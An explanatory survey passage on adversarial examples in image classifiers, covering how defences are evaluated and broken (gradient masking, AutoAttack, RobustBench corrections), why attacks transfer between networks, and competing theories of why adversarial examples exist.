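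The k-Winners-Take-All defence masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a small change to the image can alter which values it keeps. The network's scores stay roughly constant over a tiny region and then jump. Changing the image by less than 0.1% could cross several of these regions. The gradient describes only the region that the image is in, so PGD found errors mostly by luck.

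Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. The defence's designers had reported 13.1% accuracy with an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% with an adversarially trained one. The attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%.

Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the image and checking whether the network's scores shifted too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of them. Their evaluation had no obvious warning signs, but the attacks they used produced unusual images. PGD pushes the network to extreme confidence, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops beside the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer.

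Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and looked for a perturbed image $x'$ whose logits $Z$ matched that image's, by minimising

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

The detector now caught only 17% of the attacks, and a more elaborate version that used ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attack also made the altered images resistant to noise, the detector caught none. The attack succeeded because its objective included evading the detector. An attack that aims only for a wrong answer can fail against such a defence even if its search is perfect.

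### The checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues that the previous section drew on, builds on this experience and asks designers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A defence may rely on a secret only if its owner can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't work it out by sending queries. Fresh random numbers qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can subtract it.

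Many of their practical checks test the attack rather than the network:

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | If this finds more errors, the first search was too short. |
| Start from at least ten random points | One starting point may lead nowhere. |
| Use attacks that played no part in training | The network may have learned to mask its gradients against the training attack alone. |
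| Fix the defence's random choices | If the attack still fails, the attack is probably faulty. |
| Remove the defence and attack what is left | If the attack still fails, some other component is blocking it by accident. |
| Try a new attack on a defence already known to be broken | The attack may be incapable of succeeding against anything. |

PGD usually converges within 100 to 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255, but it needed a million steps against one defence. Attacks that don't use gradients can need more than 100,000 queries per image.

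Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences fail at least one. They also want designers to publish their code and trained networks. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. By the guide's estimate, only one paper re-evaluates earlier defences for every ten that propose new ones.

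### Four attacks and the worst result

Croce and Hein noticed that even papers that tried to follow the guide could get the evaluation wrong, so they built a test that leaves nothing for the user to adjust. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps from one start.
2. APGD with the DLR loss, which ignores the scale of the logits, for 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes.
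3. FAB, which looks for the nearest error, also for 100 steps toward each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, for 5,000 queries.

An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds. The accuracies of four CIFAR-10 defences, in per cent, show why this helps.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Reported by designers |
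|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the usual training loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Every attack except APGD with the DLR loss fails badly on at least one of these networks. That attack was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack on any network that Croce and Hein tested. The attacks also succeed on different images, so combining them lowers the score further. Against bilateral adversarial training, the best single attack left 31.19% of images correctly classified, and the combination left 29.35%.

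Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower accuracy than the designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of those. Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack.

### RobustBench's rules and corrections

AutoAttack became the standard test for the RobustBench ranking, and it still was in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The ranking excludes defences that a fixed set of attacks can't test reliably. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set three conditions for a network:

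- Its input gradients must not be zero in general, because gradient attacks would have nothing to follow.
- It must give the same output each time for the same image, because randomness makes both gradients and black-box searches noisy.
- It must not run an optimisation loop when classifying an image, because computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

These conditions exclude some potentially useful ideas, such as randomised smoothing, which uses noise to obtain real certificates of robustness. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the ranking and plan to relax them if someone develops reliable standard tests for the excluded defences.

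AutoAttack also flags results that might be unreliable. RobustBench's maintainers then run adaptive attacks and invite others to do the same, and the ranking lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. RobustBench has corrected several CIFAR-10 scores this way. In three of the cases below, the defence was added to a network that has its own entry, so the table also includes that network's score.

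| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Same network without the addition | What lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% | APGD with BPDA |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% | Examples computed on the original network |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | not listed | 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD |

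MeanSparse modifies a trained network by replacing internal values close to their average with that average. This creates flat stretches like those in the rounding example, which BPDA can work around. MeanSparse had appeared to improve the top-ranked network by 1.57 points, but after the correction of 2.18 points, the modified network scored 0.61 points below the original.

Stable Neural ODE added a block based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network. The block seemed to raise the network's robustness score by almost 5 points, but this gain became a loss of more than 2 points when testers attacked the modified network with adversarial examples computed on the original. AutoAttack had flagged this defence and k-Winners-Take-All, but neither version of MeanSparse, so an unflagged score can still be false.

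The 7.40% for k-Winners-Take-All may itself be too high. Tramèr and colleagues obtained 0.16%, but they attacked a different network with the same defence, so the ranking mentions their result without using it as the score.

### Is the standard test strong enough?

Later attacks have often lowered AutoAttack's accuracy figures for networks trained by plain adversarial training, but usually only slightly. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a program that builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever one fools the most additional images per extra step of computation. They built one set for each norm, using a single CIFAR-10 network each time, and ran these sets unchanged on 45 highly ranked networks. For 29 of these networks, they found a lower accuracy than anyone had before.

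A defence can also mask gradients without any suspicious component. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes putting a small trainable network in front of an ordinary classifier. The combined network is differentiable throughout but still resists gradient attacks. Square Attack can find some of the hidden errors in one such network, but it does much worse against an ensemble that picks at random among several such networks. These ensembles scored close to the best results under AutoAttack. RobustBench's rules ban randomness, so its ranking would exclude them, but a researcher who runs AutoAttack without checking those rules could easily be misled.

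*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, cites evidence that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, causes masking for some combinations of batch size, learning rate and other settings. It also cites work showing that earlier tests overstated the robustness of defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise step by step, because the tests computed gradients incorrectly and cleaned each image only once. The review describes reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving".

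Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own. Language models could change this by reading a defence's code and writing an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can do so on 75 defences. 24 were published defences rewritten as simply as possible for a self-study course, and the other 51 were research code. An attack counted as a success if it reduced accuracy to less than half its original value.

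The language model worked as an agent, running code and revising it after seeing the results. It had to get the defence to classify an image, make the calculation differentiable, apply FGSM, and then extend this to PGD. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the textbook defences but only 13% of the real ones. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the textbook ones (54%).

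Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and successfully applied FGSM to 13 and PGD to 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary programming. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. But when a defence had obfuscated gradients, so that PGD ran but failed, the agent never found the right fix. Coding agents have improved much since these tests in early 2025, so the 21% is not a limit on what current models can do.

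## Why does an example made on one network fool another?

Adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made on, which researchers call transfer. The source is the network the attacker uses to compute the example, and the target is the network that then classifies it. An attacker who can't inspect a system can make examples on a substitute network and use them against that system. Someone measuring reliability can use transfer to see how much two models fail on the same inputs.

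### Networks trained on separate data

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on each. They then made the smallest perturbations they could find that fooled the first network on every test digit, and gave the altered digits to the second. The second network misread 5.9% of them, compared with 2.1% of ordinary digits and 2.4% of digits with random noise of about the same size, so most of the examples did not transfer. A third network, which had different layer sizes but was trained on the same half of the data as the first, misread 26.2% of them.

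When the team enlarged the perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, keeping the same directions, the network trained on the other half of the data now misread 43% of the digits, although random noise of that size made it misread only 2.7%. The network trained on the same half misread 98% of the digits with the enlarged perturbations.

A minimal perturbation stops just past the source network's decision boundary. If the target network's boundary is slightly further away in that direction, the target still gives the right answer, but a larger perturbation in the same direction fools both. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the perturbation.

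### Do networks resemble the same linear classifier?

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that different models often give the same wrong answer to an adversarial example. They argued that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that could be learned from the same data. That classifier's weights are similar when it is trained on different samples of the data, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights also lines up with another's.

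To test this, they made adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier, which is linear, and an RBF network, which is not. Among the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit 54.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. The gap is partly due to the RBF network making fewer mistakes. When each model was compared with the maxout network only on examples that both got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

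Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement, and even the RBF network agreed far more often. It also predicted the softmax classifier's answer 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too. But some digits look alike, and any two classifiers might confuse the same pairs. The 30-point gap in agreement between the softmax classifier and the RBF network is better evidence for the linear account, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that this account doesn't explain every shared mistake.

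A later experiment made adversarial examples without a source model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in MNIST, then shifted each image by a Euclidean distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. People could still read the digits, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. For this task, simple statistics of the data are enough to find a direction to which many models are vulnerable, although the convolutional network is less so.

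### Different kinds of model

Transfer isn't limited to neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared five kinds of MNIST classifier:

- neural networks
- logistic regression
- support vector machines, here linear classifiers that leave the widest possible gap between classes
- decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about pixels
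- nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training digits

They first trained five models of each kind, each on a separate set of 10,000 digits. Examples transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time, and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. The rates were lower for the other three kinds.

They then tested transfer from one kind of model to another. Examples made on logistic regression fooled a support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the source model. The attack on decision trees made changes only about a tenth as large as the others, so its examples were less likely to transfer. Five different models voting together still misread up to 44.14% of the examples.

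Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent each one 800 queries, trained a logistic regression model on its answers, and used that model to make adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of these examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

### Why a chosen wrong answer rarely transfers

MNIST is a simple dataset on which even linear models do well. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer on ImageNet instead, using 100 photographs that five well-known networks all classified correctly. They allowed large perturbations, with a root mean square change of about 23 steps out of 255. Perturbations below 2 steps fooled the network they were made on but didn't transfer well to the others.

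The larger untargeted examples transferred easily. When they were made on one network, the other four classified only 5 to 39% of them correctly. But when the attack aimed for a particular wrong label, a different network gave that label only 0 to 4% of the time.

To see why, Liu and colleagues changed the pixels of one photograph along two directions at once and mapped the labels that each network gave. One direction followed the gradient of a network called VGG-16 and the other was random. The regions in which the networks gave the correct label had similar shapes and sizes, so a change that left one network's region usually left the others' too. Further out, the networks gave different wrong labels. Each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the map, so changes along these two directions could not produce most target labels.

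Unlike the other networks, VGG-16 also had a small pocket of wrong answers inside its region of correct answers. A search for the nearest error could end in such a pocket, and the resulting example would fool only VGG-16.

These measurements fit the linear account poorly. If all the networks resembled one linear classifier, their input gradients should point in similar directions, but Liu and colleagues found them almost perpendicular. The gradients could still share a small component. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.03 would look like zero but still be ten times what chance produces. Even so, the result suggests that most of each network's gradient on ImageNet is not shared with the others.

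Attacking several networks at once favours directions that they share. Liu and colleagues computed each example on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. The fifth network now gave the chosen wrong label for 11 to 46% of the examples, although the perturbations were somewhat larger, at about 30 steps. Untargeted examples needed perturbations of only about 17 steps, and the fifth network classified at most 6% of them correctly. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that the attack's loss falls exponentially with the number of source networks, although with only a few sources, the success rate depends heavily on which ones the attacker picks.

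### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

How many directions can two networks share? Tramèr and colleagues looked for perturbations at right angles to one another that all fool the same network on the same image. If the loss is close to linear, a perturbation works whenever enough of it points along the gradient. Write $\alpha$ for the smallest cosine with the gradient that is enough to cause an error. The largest number of perpendicular directions that reach it, in a space of $d$ dimensions, is

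$$k = \min\big(\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor,\; d\big).$$

This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1. If the budget is five times the length of the shortest perturbation that works, $\alpha$ is 1/5 and there are 25 such directions.

On MNIST, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 5, the team found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled a fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper one. Random mixtures of the 44 directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Transfer was much lower between two convolutional networks, where about 15 directions fooled the first and only two of those also fooled the second.

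Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. In the adversarial direction, a neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and another network's boundary was only 0.32 nearer or further. This fits the 2013 experiment, in which modestly enlarging the perturbations made many more examples transfer.

The networks seem to be alike in how they respond to pixels, not in their internal calculations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared ordinary attacks on image classifiers, which change pixels, with attacks that changed the values inside a hidden layer. The pixel changes transferred to other networks, but the hidden-layer changes transferred little or not at all. Two networks may use the same patterns in an image but represent them differently inside. In one theory of why adversarial examples exist, these patterns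 are real but fragile clues to the correct label.

### One perturbation for many images

Some perturbations carry over between images as well as between networks. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to build a single pattern that changes a network's answer on most photographs. The procedure starts with a blank pattern and works through a set of images. If the current pattern doesn't change the network's answer on an image, DeepFool computes the smallest addition that does. The procedure adds this to the pattern, brings the total back within the allowed size, and moves on to the next image. It repeats the set until the pattern works on enough of the images.

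The patterns were built from 10,000 training images and could change each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. They changed the answers of six ImageNet networks on 78 to 94% of 50,000 new photographs. Even a pattern built from 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, changed the answers on more than 30% of new photographs.

The pattern computed on VGG-19 also changed the answers of the other five networks on 54 to 74% of photographs, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39%. Processing the images in a different order produced a substantially different pattern, so there is no single universal pattern to block. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that most altered photographs received one of a few dominant labels, and suggested that these labels cover large regions of the space of images.

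### Stronger attacks can transfer worse

An attack that searches harder on the source network can rely on details that other networks don't have. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. The table shows how often examples made on ResNet-50 fooled that network and three others, for 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. ViT is a vision transformer, and the other networks are convolutional.

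| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| With momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |
| Reverse adversarial perturbation | 99.9% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23.8% |

The iterative attack fooled the source network twice as often as the single step but did worse on every other network in the table. Momentum steadies the search by combining each gradient with earlier ones. Variance tuning also uses gradients at nearby points. The last attack adds a disturbance that works against it while it searches, so that it ends in a region where small changes don't undo the error. All three methods make the attack depend less on the exact shape of the source's loss. The attacks still transferred much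 less well to the vision transformer than to the convolutional networks.

### Shared parts and shared training

Many developers download a backbone, a large network that someone else has trained on general images, and adapt it to their own task. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that an attacker who knows only the backbone can make examples that transfer to the adapted network better than those made on almost any stand-in.

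Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated the effect of a shared backbone from the effects of other things two models may have in common. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, combining six backbone designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They attacked each detector with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tried the resulting examples on all the others. One attack was a version of AutoAttack without the DLR loss, which needs at least three classes. The other was a Carlini–Wagner attack averaged over small random changes such as rotations and shifts.

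The table gives the percentage-point increase in transfer when the source and target shared one characteristic and the researchers held the other relevant ones fixed.

| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Both convolutional or both transformers | 3.73 | 7.12 |

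Every characteristic increased transfer under both attacks, but the order of their effects differed between the two. How similar two models look therefore depends on the attack used to compare them. The study trained each combination only once, so it didn't measure how much the results vary when the same detector is retrained.

Transfer also depends on the training method. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network designs on adversarial examples and compared them with ordinary versions. The transfer test used four small designs as sources and eight larger ones as targets, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 on ImageNet. The figures are the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

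| Source | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Examples made on adversarially trained networks transferred better than examples made on ordinary networks, by about 6 points when the target was an ordinary network and 35 points when it was adversarially trained. A developer who tests an adversarially trained network only with examples from ordinary networks would greatly overestimate its resistance to transferred examples.

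An older MNIST result suggests the opposite. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made on their adversarially trained network caused an error rate of only 40.9% on an ordinary network. But its adversarial training used only one-step examples, and examples made on the ordinary network fooled it slightly more often than its own did (19.6% versus 17.9%). That difference is a warning sign of gradient masking, which would also make the network a poor source of examples that fool other networks.

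### What transfer adds to a reliability measurement

Robust accuracy describes one model at a time. Suppose two models classify the same set of altered images and each gets 40% of them wrong. If their failures were independent, both would be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the images. Write $t$ for the share of the first model's errors that the second also gets wrong. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = 0.4\,t .$$

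Suppose two models each misclassify 40% of the images, and let $t$ be the fraction of the first model's errors that the second also gets wrong. If their errors are independent, $t = 0.4$ and both models are wrong on 16% of the images. If $t = 0.8$, both are wrong on 32%, even though each model's error rate is still 40%. This matters to anyone who uses the second model to check the first, because the second would be right on only 20% of the first one's errors, compared with 60% if the errors were independent.

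Some of the overlap may come from images that are hard for every model. Suppose each model fails on 10% of the altered images in an easy half and 70% in a hard half, independently within each half. Each model fails on 40% overall, but both fail on 25% (the average of 1% and 49%), more than the 16% expected if their failures were independent across the whole set. Testing the models with random noise of the same size shows how much of the overlap occurs without adversarial perturbations. In the 2013 experiment, random noise caused an error rate of 2.7%, while transferred perturbations caused one of 43%, so hard digits explain little of that result.

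Testers also have to decide which images to count. Tramèr and colleagues counted only images that both models had classified correctly before the change and whose altered versions fooled the source. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues counts every wrong answer to an altered image, so it can include mistakes the target would have made anyway. Its adversarially trained target misclassified 40.0% of the FGSM examples, 39.7% of the iterative ones and 40.6% of those made with momentum. Such similar rates suggest that many of the errors were unrelated to the attack.

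With such precautions, transfer can measure how similar two models are. Hwang, Chun and colleagues (2022) used it to compare network designs in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*.

### Why low transfer does not prove robustness

Every example that transfers is a real error by the target, but a failure to transfer may only mean that the attacker chose the wrong source. With full access to the deepfake detectors, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack both succeeded on more than 99% of images on average. When Mamede and colleagues used examples made on the other detectors, average success across all those sources fell to 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for Carlini–Wagner, which could easily be mistaken for robustness.

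The average success rate rose to 96.37% when an image counted as an error if an example from any eligible source fooled the target. It was still 64.48% without the sources that had the target's backbone design or had seen all of its training data. These rates are upper limits for an attacker with this collection of examples, because choosing the best example for each image requires knowing how the target responds.

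Nobody can test every possible source network. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) therefore recommend testing at least three, including one whose internal responses to the same inputs resemble the target's and one whose responses don't. They expect this to cover more kinds of error than several similar networks would.

Two models can both be easy to fool even when the attacks that work on one fail on the other. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The team then changed two central pixels in every image so that their values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, and retrained both models. The quadratic model could now classify an image from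 the product of the two values, while the linear model couldn't and kept relying on the rest of the digit. FGSM still fooled the linear model, and reversing the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model.

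## Why do adversarial examples exist?

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. A good explanation has to account for why the perturbations are tiny, usually look like noise, and often transfer to separately trained networks. It also has to explain why the perturbations that fool an adversarially trained network are larger and begin to resemble recognisable shapes.

### Are networks too linear?

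Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of neural networks, which lets many small changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tested this explanation directly. Along a straight line between two images, a ReLU network's output is made of linear segments, and a new segment starts wherever a unit switches on or off. The paper describes a way to find every segment. The input to each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate along the line, so a single division gives the point where it crosses zero. The method then repeats this for the second layer within each segment, and so on.

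The lines from images to their FGSM versions crossed many segments, whereas each line would be a single segment if the linear account held exactly. For a normally trained network, FGSM lines typically had 1.36 times as many segments per unit of length as lines in random directions, although about a quarter of them had no more. The gradients along the FGSM lines also differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, so the network was not close to linear along them.

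These results rule out the strict version of the linear account, but not a looser one. The effect of a step depends only on the gradient's component along that step, which can stay constant while the rest of the gradient changes. If the gradient goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5), the change is 250% of its original length, but a step along the first axis still raises the output at the same rate. Montanari and Wu's theorem on random networks requires only this weaker kind of linearity.

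Their proof also helps explain why perturbations look like noise. In a network with one hidden layer and random weights, the input gradient is almost entirely random noise. For an input with $n$ values, the part that resembles the input makes up only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the gradient's length. But two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients, so adversarial examples for one shouldn't fool the other. Transfer must therefore come from something the networks learn. Theory about trained networks is more limited. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that some trained two-layer networks are vulnerable, but it assumes at most about $\sqrt{n}$ training examples, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000.

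Adversarial training is another problem for the linear account. In the 2019 experiments, networks trained to resist attacks had as few as one fifth as many segments as ordinary networks for the same change in the input, so they were closer to linear. A linear function with a shallow slope is hard to exploit, which suggests that the steepness of a network's response matters more than its linearity.

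### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that the decision boundary tilts along directions in which natural images hardly vary, until it lies close to the data. Suppose all cats are near the point (1, 0) and all dogs near (−1, 0), with almost no variation in the second coordinate. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1$ and one that uses the sign of $x_1 + 10x_2$ both get every animal right, but the first one's boundary is at a distance of 1 from these two points, while the second one's is only $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, away.

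The shortest perturbation points mostly along $x_2$. Real images barely vary along that direction, so the perturbation would look like noise to a person. Adversarial training would penalise the tilt of the decision boundary. This account explains transfer less well, because it requires a further reason why the boundaries of separately trained networks tilt in the same directions.

### Does high dimension make errors inevitable?

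Other explanations are based on the number of input dimensions. In many high-dimensional distributions, any region that contains a noticeable share of the inputs is close to nearly all the other inputs. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) and *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) both make arguments of this kind.

For inputs whose values follow independent standard bell curves, the result is exact. If a classifier is wrong on a share $p$ of inputs, the share of inputs within a Euclidean distance $t$ of an error is at least

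$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + t\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. With an error rate of 1%, at least half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error and 99% are within 4.65. These distances don't depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical length of an input grows with its square root. With 3,072 values, an input's length is about 55, so almost every input has an error within 8% of its length.

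The proof assumes that the classifier makes some errors and that the inputs are spread out in this way. It doesn't assume anything else about the classifier, so it would apply equally to a person. If photographs were spread out like this, small changes should also fool people on most photographs. Yet people classify the same images reliably, and the perturbations that fool networks rarely fool them. (This isn't conclusive, because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system to look for the worst perturbation.)

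Real photographs probably violate the second assumption. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions. Montanari and Wu point out that the geometric argument explains why errors are everywhere but not why a gradient step finds them so easily. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy without changing how the test images are distributed, so the geometry of the data can't be the only reason ordinary networks score near zero.

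### Learning from mislabelled pictures

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many perturbations work because they change real clues to the correct label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, coded as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

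$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. Suppose an image has two independent features. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, the first feature gives 84.1% accuracy and the second gives 97.7%. The best classifier that uses both weights the second 40 times as heavily as the first and reaches 98.7%. But shifting the second feature by 0.2 toward the other class reverses its average, and accuracy falls to 9%. A classifier that used only the first feature would still be about 79% accurate after a shift of the same size in that feature.

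To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the labels look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every image of one class to the same other class.
3. Perturb the image slightly, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, so that the network gives the chosen class.
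4. Label the perturbed image with that class.
5. Train a new network on these images, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

A picture of a dog might be labeled "cat", with only the perturbation having anything to do with cats. If perturbations were meaningless quirks of the network they were made to fool, a new network trained on these pictures should learn nothing useful about real cats.

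| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. In the last row, a network that had learned only from the visible animals would have called every dog a cat and scored close to zero.

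In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original. An ordinary network trained on the resulting images was fairly robust on normal test images, even when its design differed from that of the network used to make them. Because only the training data changed, the result is causal evidence that the data affect robustness.

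The account also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with fixed wrong labels. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### Replies to the experiment

Several researchers published replies in the journal *Distill*. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations had also added faint traces of robust features. For example, a feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation might be able to shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature averages 0 across the images labelled "cat" before the attack and 0.1 after it, which is a weak but correct clue. With fixed labels, every image labelled "cat" started as a dog, so the feature is −0.9 after the attack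 and has the wrong sign for a cat.

Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test images when trained with the random labels, but only 6.81% with the fixed labels. Robust features therefore explain part of the 63.3% accuracy obtained with random labels, but Goh found no sign that they contribute to the 43.7% obtained with fixed labels.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that do not teach a new network anything useful. The attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class $t$, while also keeping ten other networks $f_i$ on the correct class $y$:

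$$\text{minimise } L_f(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L_{f_i}(x', y) .$$

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The fixed rule shifted each label to the next class, so the table also gives accuracy on test images with labels shifted the same way.

| Perturbations | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
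|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

When trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to associate the visible objects with their wrong labels. The attack had fooled the original network 98.6% of the time, so many adversarial examples don't depend on features that other networks share. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

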